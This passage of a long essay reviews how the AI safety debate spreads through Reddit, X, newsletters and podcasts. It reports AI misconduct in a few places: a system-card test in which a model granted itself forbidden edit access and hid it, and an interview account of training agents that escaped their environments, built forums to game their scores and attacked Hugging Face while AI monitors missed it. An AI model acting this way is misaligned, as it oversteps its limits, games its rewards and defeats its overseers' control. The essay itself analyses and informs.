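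GPT-5 also listed 107 points on which the two platforms agreed and 102 on which they disagreed. These totals don't mean much, because the model had instructions to look for both and sometimes classified jokes as sincere opinions. A single comparison also can't show polarization, since the two groups may have disagreed just as much five years earlier.

### Pro-AI and anti-AI communities on Reddit

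Reddit's communities, called subreddits, have their own moderators, and some exist to oppose or defend AI. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, written between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. Fifteen of the subreddits opposed AI, four supported it, two hosted arguments between the sides, and four hosted general discussion of AI. The researchers measured toxicity, meaning language rude or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion.

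GPT-5.4-mini labelled the posts for toxicity, after three people had labelled a sample of 766. The model flagged 79% of the posts the people considered toxic, and they agreed with 73% of its flags. Its labels were far from perfect, but the difference between subreddits was large. It labelled 30.0% of posts toxic in those devoted to the conflict, compared with 4.4% in the general ones.

The targets of toxic posts also differed. About two thirds of toxic posts in general subreddits attacked AI systems and companies, while about two thirds of those in pro-AI subreddits attacked people who oppose AI. Anti-AI subreddits were more mixed. Attacks on AI's supporters made up 46.5% of their toxic posts and came mostly from the three largest communities, while toxic posts in several smaller ones mainly insulted the technology.

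The toxic share rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 but then stayed roughly level, even as the number of posts grew enormously, which counts against the idea that the sides are growing steadily more hostile. Of the three kinds of subreddit devoted to the conflict, those where both sides argue had the lowest rate, at 24.7%, though the difference could be due to chance. These results show no sign that meeting opponents makes people ruder.

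Many of these communities are about AI-generated art rather than the risk of catastrophe, and the researchers labelled only posts, not the comments below them. Still, Reddit is an unusually clear example of people deliberately dividing an audience. In 2023, moderators of an anti-AI subreddit said they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did so were down. Three years later, someone in a pro-AI subreddit asked why it did not use a bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits. Members of such communities often hear about their opponents, mostly from people who dislike those opponents.

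### X and links to Substack

A platform can also separate audiences without banning anyone, by making it harder to reach other sites from it. Many people who write about AI safety publish their longer work on Substack and announce it on X, so they depend on links from X to Substack.

In December 2022, Twitter announced a short-lived policy of removing links to several rivals, including Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon and Truth Social, according to Geist. Musk said there should be "no more relentless free advertising of competitors" (Fortune, 2023). Substack was not on the list. In April 2023, Substack announced Notes, a Twitter-like feed of short posts. Within days, Fortune reported, Twitter was blocking likes, retweets and comments on tweets that linked to Substack newsletters, and Substack writers could no longer embed tweets in their posts.

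By November 2024, the problem seemed to affect links in general. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Musk had indicated X gave less reach to posts with links. He called posting them "lazy linking" and suggested describing the content in the post and putting the link in a reply (TechRound). Following this advice became a habit, which added a step between a claim and the evidence for it.

X has since changed its account of how it treats links, not always consistently. In October 2025 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that X did not reduce their reach (Roboin, *Is “posts with links are penalized” on X a myth?*, 2025), and he repeated the denial in April 2026. But in July 2026 Bier told Mark Zuckerberg that there was no need to put links in replies "anymore", and when the investor Paul Graham asked whether X had stopped penalising them, Musk answered, "We haven't for over a year" (PPC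 Land, 2026). These remarks imply that X had previously penalised links.

X now says it does not penalise links, and its statements make no exception for Substack. Linked posts may still do badly. PPC Land found no rule against links in the code that X published in January 2026, but the model did not predict clicks on outside links. Someone who spends twenty minutes reading a linked essay may therefore do less for the post's score than someone who likes the post and scrolls on. Bier gave a similar explanation in 2025, saying that people who open a link tend to forget to like or reply to the post.

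PPC Land also reported that posts with links got 94% fewer views than comparable posts without them. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from X's ranking, since users may be less interested in posts that send them elsewhere. Kucharski, in *How much does X suppress Substack links?*, describes how easily such measurements go wrong. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, suggested that traffic from X was recovering, then explained that X's new browser was loading pages before users had seen them, so much of the apparent recovery probably didn't come from real visits. Kucharski's own comparison of X and Bluesky could not separate the effect of suppressed links from a general loss of interest in X.

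After Musk's statement, AI safety researcher Steven Adler rightly noted that links might never have carried a direct penalty and that indirect pressures against them might remain. In August 2026 X published more of the code that affects visibility and began testing a tool that shows users any labels limiting their posts (Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The tool can reveal a deliberate restriction, but presumably not whether a model predicts fewer likes for posts with links.

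### When the same people read both

Even if nearly everyone who reads about AI safety on Substack also uses X, many people who follow the debate on X may not read about it on Substack. The debate could therefore still be fragmented.

If 10,000 people follow the debate on X, 2,000 subscribe to a Substack newsletter about it, and 1,800 do both, then 90% of the subscribers also follow the debate on X, but only 18% of the people following it on X get the newsletter. An argument that starts on X would probably reach the subscribers. A refutation published in the newsletter would miss 8,200 of the 10,000 people on X unless someone posted it there, ideally with a visible link.

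The 1,800 people who use both may simply use X for quick exchanges and Substack for longer arguments. Newton seems to see the two platforms this way, and mentioned X "(or Substack)" as places to take part in the same policy conversation. But even these people may not encounter both sides. They might subscribe only to newsletters they agree with, while the For You feed on X shows them posts like those they have enjoyed before.

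To tell whether the debate is fragmented, it would be better to sample arguments from Substack and check how their opponents on X respond than to count shared users. The debate is connected if the opponents answer the actual arguments, and fragmented if they answer only a caricature or don't know the arguments exist, regardless of how many people use both platforms.

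## Newsletters as filters and commentary

Newsletters that cover AI safety mainly summarise new papers, follow and argue about the week's events, or publish their own reporting or research. Many do some of each.

### A digest of papers

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, while he was a PhD student at Berkeley. It grew out of a seminar at the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where someone suggested that the researchers take turns finding new papers for each other. Shah was already summarising papers for his own notes, so he volunteered to do the whole job. Just under two months later, he opened the newsletter to the public.

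*Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) describes how Rohin Shah produced each issue. He entered each paper in a spreadsheet, usually with a summary and his opinion, and a script turned the new entries into an email. An issue took 15 to 20 hours, including two to five from Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who also wrote summaries.

Shah later distinguished two kinds of summary in *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* (2021). An "advertisement" gives a paper's problem and results so that readers can decide whether to read it. An "explanation" also gives the main ideas behind the results, so that readers may not need to read the paper. He wrote more explanations as time went on, but he thought his opinions were probably the newsletter's most important feature. People who write papers tend to believe in their own ideas, and a researcher who did not do the work can judge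 it with more detachment.

The *Alignment Newsletter* had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on it. Its last issue, number 173, came out that July.

### One issue of *Import AI*

Jack Clark's *Import AI* is also mainly a digest, with a wider range of subjects and more speculation. For *Import AI 482*, from the second half of November 2026, Clark chose four items:

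- a benchmark from Shenzhen that tests how well AI models can speed up software for Huawei's chips
- a test of scientific judgement from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States
- a new company, Noeri, which wants many specialised models to replace a few giant ones
- a collection of 105,263 samples of images and other data, recorded by one drone observing others

The issue ends with a short story by Clark about people who have to understand machines' inventions before the machines may use them.

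The Livermore item begins with the researchers' reason for their test. They argue that a confident wrong number does more harm than honest uncertainty because later users can't tell it is wrong. Clark then describes the task, in which an AI agent has to work out the thermal properties of an unknown material. The agent gets the results of one heating experiment, can design four more, and has a simulator of how heat moves through the sample. The simulator may be too coarse or may leave out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides, and nobody tells the agent about these flaws. The agent must report each property with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

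Clark mostly quotes the paper for the results. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models were never reliable. Clark adds that the successful models tried to measure where the simulator was accurate and based their estimates on that.

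Clark comments on every item under the heading "Why this matters". Clark takes this paper as a further sign of an era of AI-driven science, and of the most powerful models getting better at generalising and coping with changes in their surroundings. The second conclusion goes well beyond what a test built on one laboratory problem can support. The item gives no success rates, so readers have to open the paper to learn how large the gap between the models was. But the quotation includes the important qualifications about the faulty simulator and the default settings, and Clark links to the paper and its leaderboard.

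### Commentary, reporting and research

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is the best-known running commentary. Mowshowitz publishes about five posts a week, including a long AI update. The update starts with what language models are useful for, then covers their harms and benefits, the week's releases, catastrophic risk and the public argument about it. Mowshowitz says he cannot check every fact at this speed and often corrects posts after publication. The corrections appear in the web version, so the emailed copy may still contain the errors.

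The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation, publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which covers the news for readers without a technical background. It also publishes the *ML Safety Newsletter*, which summarises papers, and *AI Frontiers*, which carries essays by specialists.

*Transformer*, edited by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, employs reporters. In April 2026, Transformer (2026) published an article by Celia Ford on the 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Ford first explained why Anthropic could call the model its best-aligned so far and also say that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. According to the card, a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. Ford then described a test in which the model gave itself permission to edit something it should not have had access to, and hid what it had done. The facts all came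 from Anthropic, and Ford selected two pages' worth and explained them. Unlike most digests, *Transformer* requires its reporters to put any criticism to its target before publishing.

Nathan Lambert's *Interconnects* draws on his research experience. He used to lead post-training, the later stages of a model's training, for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, the newsletter's about page, he now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on open AI science. He uses new models himself before reviewing them. This costs hundreds of dollars a month, which subscriptions help to pay for.

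| Newsletter | Main writers | Frequency | Funding | Subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Newsletter*, 2018–2022 | Shah, at Berkeley and later DeepMind | Weekly, with gaps | Mainly the writers' own time | Over 2,600 (May 2022) |
| *Import AI* | Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | Weekly | Optional paid subscriptions | Not on its about page |
| *Don't Worry About the Vase* | Mowshowitz, independent writer and consultant | About five posts a week | Voluntary paid subscriptions | Not on its about page |
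| *AI Safety Newsletter* | Staff of the Center for AI Safety | About every two weeks | Donors | Over 23,000 (May 2026) |
| *Transformer* | A newsroom of four at Transformer | Two or three emails a week | Mainly Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder | Over 11,000 (April 2026) |
| *Interconnects* | Lambert of Interconnects, head of Trillium Labs | One to three times a week | Paid subscriptions | Over 80,000 (August 2026) |

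Newsletters find some subscribers through social media. The Alignment Newsletter gained 112 subscribers in one week of 2018, mostly because the policy researcher Miles Brundage recommended it on Twitter. *Transformer* runs paid campaigns on LinkedIn and hoped to reach 20,000 subscribers by the end of 2026.

### The case for relying on a few curators

The most obvious benefit of a newsletter is that it saves readers time. About 450 people opened a typical issue of the Alignment Newsletter in 2019. If an issue took 20 hours to write, it saved time overall as long as it saved each of them about three minutes. Shah thought that at most 200 of the 889 subscribers could be AI safety researchers, so perhaps a fairer test counts only 100 readers, who would each have to save 12 minutes. A good summary would save a reader that much by showing that one paper wasn't worth reading.

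Shah was less confident than this arithmetic suggests. He mainly hoped researchers would learn about work outside their specialities, but he did not know whether they did. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and found it very hard to tell why those he didn't already know had signed up.

Curators can also supply context. AI researchers often complain about press coverage of their work. In *38.4*, an episode of the *AI X-risk Research Podcast*, Filan (2025) discussed the reasons with Hashim, including newsrooms' limited resources and differences in how journalists and AI researchers see the technology's future. Both problems affect specialist newsletters less.

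Newsletters may be most valuable for reminding readers of older work, since social media feeds favour recent posts. In *Import AI 480*, Clark reported that a startup had trained a model across two groups of computers about 9,000 miles apart, and pointed out that an earlier issue had covered a model more than twice as large trained in a similar way. Readers who saw only the startup's announcement could easily have thought its model was a record. Clark also used issue 480 to revisit a 2016 NASA paper that expected AI to reach the level of a monkey by 2040, and judged that AI was already around that level. Few people reread ten-year-old forecasts at all, though this check is loose because monkey-level AI is not well defined.

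### One person's taste

If most people in a small field read the same newsletter, they may adopt its writer's preferences. Shah worried about this in 2019, fearing an information cascade in which researchers believe something because they read it in a newsletter, then become too confident because everyone around them believes it too.

He gave two reasons for not worrying much. First, each issue contained so much that only big ideas he repeated often were likely to spread through the whole field. Second, his most frequent theme was his opposition to how Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought about AI risk, yet their approach was still common among researchers.

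The first reason had become weaker by 2021. Shah was covering fewer papers per issue and choosing them partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He acknowledged this and added that other researchers would probably choose quite a different set. He also noted that his opinion of a paper he felt lukewarm about almost always improved after he talked to its authors. He told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, which was good advice, though a junior researcher whose paper never appeared might have found it hard to follow.

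Shah also decided early to avoid strong criticism of particular papers. He made his stronger objections on the Alignment Forum, in private or in an edition that only CHAI received, according to his 2019 retrospective. He thought this was acceptable because the field could make intellectual progress outside the newsletter. But people who read only the public edition could not tell when he strongly disagreed with a paper he summarised.

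Having several newsletters reduces the danger, but less than it would if curators didn't use each other's work. Shah found papers partly through other newsletters, and Hendrycks, who wrote summaries for Shah, now co-writes the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Shah also relied on Twitter, which he thought was increasingly showing him controversy instead of academic work. An important paper that Twitter rarely showed could therefore be missing from his newsletter too.

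### Readers who skip the source

On its subscription page, CAIS Publications, the Center for AI Safety promises "all the information you need and none of what you don't". No summary can do this for every reader, because a detail that one reader doesn't need may be necessary for another to judge a result.

Shah's figures give a rough idea of how many people look further. In 2019, 10–15% of his 889 subscribers clicked on a link in a typical issue, or 89 to 133 people. Two years later he had 2,443 subscribers, but only about 4% clicked, or roughly 98 people, so the newsletter was not sending more people to the papers.

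Few clicks could be a sign of success. Shah suggested that his fuller explanations left readers with less need to click, and he was also including fewer papers. Some people may have found the papers by other routes. But if nearly all readers stop at the summary, they will repeat any mistake in it. Shah received a comment on the newsletter's content only once every three or four weeks, and he wondered whether this meant that he was right or that he was telling people what they already believed.

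### Conflicts of interest

An Anthropic model came first in the item on Huawei's chips in *Import AI 482*, and another was one of the two successes in the Livermore test. Issue 480 opened with a mathematical proof that a startup had found using an unreleased Anthropic model. Clark did not mention being a co-founder of Anthropic in any of these items. This is on Clark's about page, which someone reading a forwarded email may never see.

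None of this shows that Clark's coverage is slanted. Outside organisations produced all three results, and issue 479 covered a test of quick decisions in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with a pass rate of only 36%. Bias would more likely affect which results get into the newsletter, and comparing a year of issues with the results Clark could have chosen would be a way to look for it. Clark says he aims to narrow the gap between what insiders and everyone else know about AI. That is a reasonable argument for having insiders write newsletters, and also for adding a sentence of disclosure to the items concerned. Shah was in a similar position by the last issue of the Alignment Newsletter, number 173, which led with a paper from DeepMind, his employer.

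Lambert has answered the objection most directly. In 2026 he became a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and to Mercor, which he calls an ally in making evaluations more transparent. In *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026) he said he would happily quit if he felt unable to speak his mind. He also argued that very few people without extreme financial conflicts are both willing and allowed to write about this subject. Few of the companies he had talked to about jobs, he said, were enthusiastic about his writing. He publishes a list of his interests and invests only in index funds. The list is more reassuring than the promise to quit, because people often don't notice when a conflict is influencing them.

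The *Ethics policy* of Casey Newton's newsletter, *Platformer*, is stricter. It forbids paid consulting and speaking for the companies the newsletter covers, and bars those companies from buying advertisements. A full-time journalist can follow such a rule more easily than a researcher can, and a field that insisted on it would lose some of its best-informed writers. Mowshowitz works as a consultant, normally for $1,000 an hour, and people can also pay him to write a post. The client's name would matter to readers of such a post.

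Money from philanthropists raises a different problem. *Transformer* depends mainly on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds a lot of AI safety research and advocacy. *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), *Transformer*'s policy, states that funders have no say in its stories and that the publication will disclose the relationship whenever it reports on them. Staff cannot own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cannot cover that company. Reporters do not have to disclose friendships, which matters because the field is small.

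A funder also doesn't need to interfere if it chooses an outlet that already shares its outlook. *Transformer* says it takes seriously the chance of transformative and dangerous AI. When Hashim launched it, he told readers that he believed AI needed regulation and that he would not hide his opinions to seem objective.

The Center for AI Safety sometimes reports on its own research. Its summary of a project on *AI Wellbeing* names the Center as the investigator, but calls the findings "consistent and surprising" without an outside researcher's assessment. Shah worried about the same problem when summarising his own posts, and saw no easy solution.

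### Automated summaries

Language models have made brief summaries very easy to produce. One January 2026 issue of The Guardrail, a weekly digest of safety papers, featured ten papers chosen from 664. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 664 would need 55 hours, so software presumably does much of the screening. The entries are advertisements in Shah's sense. One describes a paper on AI-generated training data as "addressing a critical robustness issue" without indicating how well its solution works.

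Automated summaries also make mistakes that are hard to notice. According to an online bibliography's AI-generated abstract of Shah's *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective*, the newsletter still had "high open rates and click-through rates". Shah had reported that the share of subscribers opening it had fallen from just over 50% to 39%, and the share clicking from 10–15% to 4%. The rates may still have been high for a mailing list, but the abstract omits the decline, as well as Shah's warning not to use the newsletter to evaluate people's work. Readers would have to read the original to catch these problems.

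A human writer can make the same mistakes, but readers can learn over the years how far to trust a particular one. Lambert expects distinctive personal writing to do unusually well as AI-generated text spreads. He uses language models only for copy-editing and the occasional title. *Transformer* also uses them for research and drafting, and checks the results as it would any other copy.

AI-generated text has also affected the comments on newsletters. Lambert found that his popular posts attracted large numbers of poor comments, many of them obviously written by AI, and decided in June 2026 to let only paying subscribers comment. *Import AI* has the same restriction. Limiting comments this way probably keeps the discussion more readable, but an expert who spots an error now has to pay to point it out under the post.

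## Podcasts and long interviews

A podcast host can interrupt a guest mid-argument and keep asking until the claim is clear, while a newsletter's readers can object only after it is published.

In November 2026, Patel (2026) asked the safety researcher Paul Christiano how he saw the present situation. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, replied that there was now a "pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". Patel's two follow-up questions made this vague answer more specific. Christiano said he meant a risk of AI systems taking over, and he put it nearer 10% than 1% over the next year, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them down.

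Guests can also correct their hosts. Later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think everyone would probably be dead in a couple of years, but he thought people would probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless the companies slowed down substantially. He added a condition and predicted loss of control rather than extinction. A critic writing about Kokotajlo without talking to him could easily have repeated Patel's version.

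### A dated record

A transcript records what someone believed on a particular date, which is useful in a field where forecasts change within months. Kokotajlo has given so many interviews that it should be easy to follow his views on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most tasks, will arrive.

In May 2025, Ross Douthat introduced Daniel Kokotajlo on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* as the writer of a forecast that some kind of "machine god" might exist by 2027. A month later, the description of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025) gave his prediction as AGI by 2028. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview from that September, he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029. In November 2026, he told Patel that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely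 than not in 2027.

His forecast seems to have slipped by two years and then jumped forward again. Some of this movement may be real, but only the last statement is in his own words. The others come from a host or from people describing an episode, and "might", "predicts" and "could" are different claims. Full automation of AI research and AGI are also different events. Tracing how his view changed requires reading the transcripts rather than the descriptions.

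Interviews sometimes reveal that a published document is out of date. In 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence. By August, he was explaining on a Lawfare podcast why he had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

### Missing checks and missing opponents

Michael (2026) notes in *Podcasting is Penetrating the Mainstream* that people often listen to podcasts while driving, exercising or doing chores. They cannot look up a source while doing these things, and guests who talk from memory seldom give one.

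Any checking of what is said in an interview usually happens later and elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026) went through the Christiano interview point by point four days after it, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. But he paraphrased most of the points, left some out, and told readers that Christiano's content mattered more than his own commentary. The post was closer to a summary than an audit, and someone who only heard the episode had no reason to know the post existed.

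Many interviews also lack anyone who disagrees. Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* with no "doomer" to answer him, just as there was no sceptic to answer Christiano. Patel (2026) tried a partial remedy in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, an episode on readers' objections to his essay on why he expects superintelligence by 2030. The first objection came from a commenter who asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day. The remedy is partial because Patel chose the objections and the critics could not respond to his answers.

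### Comparing guests who never met

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare the arguments of people who had not debated each other. Their material was the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. (This is the former Artificial Intelligence Podcast, on which LeCun appeared in 2019.)

The models extracted each guest's conclusions about the effects of AI and broke the argument for each one into premises. A premise could be a current fact, a forecast, a belief about what causes what, a definition or a value. The models also added unstated premises that the argument needed. DeepSeek and Claude did each task separately, and GPT-4.1 combined their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions, usually with four to seven premises each. Two people then checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations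 about 196.

For existential risk, the researchers paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, except where both came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) as contradictory. The next step was to find root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table gives the average shares, with examples from LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely.

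| Kind of premise | What LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | Whether the history of countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance | 38.6% | 19.0% |
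| Value | Nothing, since both find human extinction unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Facts accounted for much of the guests' time, but only half as large a share of their disagreements. Guests disagreed much more about what will happen and why. A LessWrong commenter found that the underlying dispute in LeCun's argument with Yudkowsky was about how much warning people would get. LeCun's dispute with Yampolskiy is similar.

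The pattern was similar for jobs, where forecasts made up 47.8% of root disagreements. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but there were too few conclusions to be sure. Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs on that topic contradicted each other.

These findings are encouraging if they are right, because evidence can change a forecast more easily than it can change someone's values. But one host chose all the guests, and his show leans towards science and technology. The 9,182 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, though the researchers allowed for this in their statistics. Guests also left 42.5% of the value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed others. In support of their findings, Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project in which opposing experts argued for months, which also traced their disagreement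 mainly to differences over causes and forecasts.

People who meet may turn out to disagree less than their separate interviews suggest. Patel expected Kokotajlo and Erdil to debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. They disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, while Erdil put it at 10–20%.

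### Specialist, general and debate shows

Technical interviews, such as those on Daniel Filan's *AI X-risk Research Podcast* (AXRP), are for people who already know the field. Filan's interview with Shakeel Hashim about press coverage was unusual for the show, but it gave listeners an editor's view of a problem rarely covered in news stories.

Long general interviews are meant for curious listeners who may not have much technical knowledge. Examples include Patel's show and the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good. In July 2026, Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Plan A was a proposal, not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). People who knew him for the forecast *AI 2027* might well have assumed otherwise. He also discussed what was likely to happen if governments did not adopt the plan.

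In the *Cognitive Revolution* episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean W. Ball discussed four requirements for AI companies that they had already proposed in *Time*, covering transparency and whistleblower protection. According to the episode description, Kokotajlo also drew on his experience at OpenAI, which is hard to fit into a short article of joint recommendations.

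Debate shows give guests an opponent, which other interviews lack. On *Doom Debates*, the host, Liron Shapira, thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe and argues with guests who don't. In June 2025, *Machine Learning Street Talk* hosted a two-hour debate between Kokotajlo, Gary Marcus and Dan Hendrycks. Kokotajlo based his forecast on the growth of computing power, while Marcus argued that nobody had solved basic problems about cognition that he had raised in 2001. Both men had already published these views, but listeners could now hear how each responded to the other's. However, debates may reward confidence over accuracy, and the show probably increased that risk by advertising this one as "explosive".

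### From Bankless to Joe Rogan

In February 2023, Yudkowsky went on *Bankless*, a podcast about cryptocurrency, and told its hosts that he expected AI to kill everyone. Most of their listeners were probably not following alignment research.

Larger and more varied shows followed. The Blaze's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025) reported Kokotajlo's conversation with the conservative host Glenn Beck about a "reckless race" to build smarter AI. Kokotajlo appeared on *Interesting Times* a few weeks later. Joe Rogan, one of the most popular podcasters in the world, interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI about security and espionage on episode *#2311* of The Joe Rogan Experience. Kokotajlo, at least, brought the debate to new audiences by going on bigger shows.

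Kokotajlo's interview with Rogan came out in September 2026, on the day Jacob Coxon announced his departure from Anthropic, as Interconnects noted. Kokotajlo had approached Rogan because AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Russian state media site ИноСМИ published a translation, *Можем все погибнуть* (2026) ("We could all die"), which shows how Rogan drew out the story.

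Rogan first asked Kokotajlo to explain the incident. He said that in May some agents had escaped the closed environments where OpenAI was training them and had set up a forum to swap tips on getting higher scores. OpenAI noticed only much later, when the forum crashed from too many messages. It fixed the flaw and restarted the training, but within a day or two the agents had built another forum, and this group then attacked Hugging Face.

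Rogan asked how nobody could have been watching. Kokotajlo replied that a few thousand employees could not read what so many agents were doing, so OpenAI relied on other AI agents to monitor them. Rogan asked whether the monitoring was weak because OpenAI had not expected this or because it was careless, and Kokotajlo leaned towards carelessness. He also said that many of the training tasks were broken and impossible to solve as intended. When Rogan asked if that was deliberate, Kokotajlo said no and blamed competition between the companies for leaving them little time for quality control.

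Many of the facts came from OpenAI's account, which Kokotajlo called vague. Kokotajlo, a former employee, also gave his opinion of who was at fault, in answer to questions that anyone might have asked. But Rogan did not check the details. When Kokotajlo estimated that about a million agents were running inside OpenAI at any moment, then said it might be a hundred thousand, Rogan did not ask where either number came from.

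Patel had written about the same incident in August, in a viral essay that he offered as a "plain English" account. The essay described three successive "civilizations" of agents, and critics thought this fanciful, according to *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026). Rogan's simple questions probably explained what had happened better than Patel's essay did.

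In October 2026, the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose started a twice-weekly podcast with the American public broadcaster NPR. According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired told their side of the story in the second episode.

### Long episodes and short clips

People benefit from the depth of a long episode only if they hear or read enough of it. Many see only a title or a clip, though nobody seems to have published figures comparing the audience for an episode's clips with that for the whole recording. Researchers can still check what a short version leaves out.

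In July 2026, Kokotajlo talked for two hours on The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). The full title gave a 70% chance of AI "going horribly wrong", but the description gave a 70% chance of human extinction. These claims differ because AI could go horribly wrong without killing everyone, for example if people permanently lost control of it. Someone who read only the title or the description would not know which claim he meant, or whether the estimate depended on companies continuing at their present speed.

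The Christiano episode had a more careful title, "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". "Could" was fair, since Christiano had given about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. But the title leaves out that condition and doesn't show whether the chance is one in three or close to certain. It also describes what AI systems would be able to do, whereas his figure of around 10% was for the risk that they would actually take over.

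A 30-second clip is about half of one percent of that 99-minute episode, but it could still include Patel's question about the size of the risk and Christiano's whole answer, with its condition. If the editor started the clip a few seconds later, viewers might hear the one-in-three figure and mistake it for the chance of a takeover. A good clip can tell people more than an hour of careless listening, but the editor has to know which sentences depend on each other.

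### OpenAI buys a talk show

In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a live technology business show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays stream for three hours every weekday. It had around 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026). Its audience is much smaller than Rogan's but includes many founders, investors and executives. Axios repeated a rumour that OpenAI had paid in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

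OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would still choose its guests and make its own editorial decisions. In the same announcement, OpenAI placed the show under Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, and said that the show's team would help with the company's communications and marketing. TheWrap reported that TBPN would also wind down its advertising business (*OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*). TBPN's team therefore both covers and promotes OpenAI, and presumably relies on it for most of its income.

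After OpenAI agreed to buy the tech talk show TBPN, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that he didn't expect the show to go any easier on the company (Axios, *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, 2026). Martin Peers of The Information called the promise of independence "irrelevant" because hard-hitting reporting had never been part of the show, according to Marketing Edge. Altman had been friends with co-host John Coogan for over a decade and had invested in Coogan's first company, and the hosts were known for banging a gong to celebrate funding rounds. If Peers is right, the purchase may change the show's coverage very little. But it makes TBPN less likely to become more critical.

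A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that a technology company can own a good show if it is committed to editorial quality, but that the more important change was OpenAI's increased proximity to the places where people form opinions. This advantage depends on the audience's trust, and the historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR that people may take TBPN less seriously if it looks like a public relations vehicle.

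One could test the promise by looking at how often critics of OpenAI appeared on the show before and after April 2026, and how it covered bad news such as the Hugging Face attack. One could then compare the results with similar shows that OpenAI does not own. No one seems to have done this yet.

Other podcasts and newsrooms have financial ties to AI companies without belonging to them. Tofel (2026) reports in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years. One of Patel's sponsors, WorkOS, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers. One of the two hosts of *Limitless*, an AI podcast, works for Anthropic as a contractor. The written notes to an episode about the Hugging Face attack disclose this, but people who only listen may never see them.

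## Research on Discord and Slack servers

On some chat servers, outsiders can watch researchers work, ask them questions and occasionally join in, whereas podcast guests mostly talk about work they have already done. Other servers are invitation-only, and much discussion happens in company workspaces and private chats that outsiders never see.

### Four meanings of "open"

People may call a research community open because anyone can join it, read its discussions, contribute to its work, or search its record later. A community can have some of these properties without the others. Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, for example, but not everyone can post there. A volunteer group on Slack's free plan may welcome everybody but lose its old discussions. People normally have to join a Discord server before they can read it, so even a server that admits everyone is hard to find through a search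 engine.

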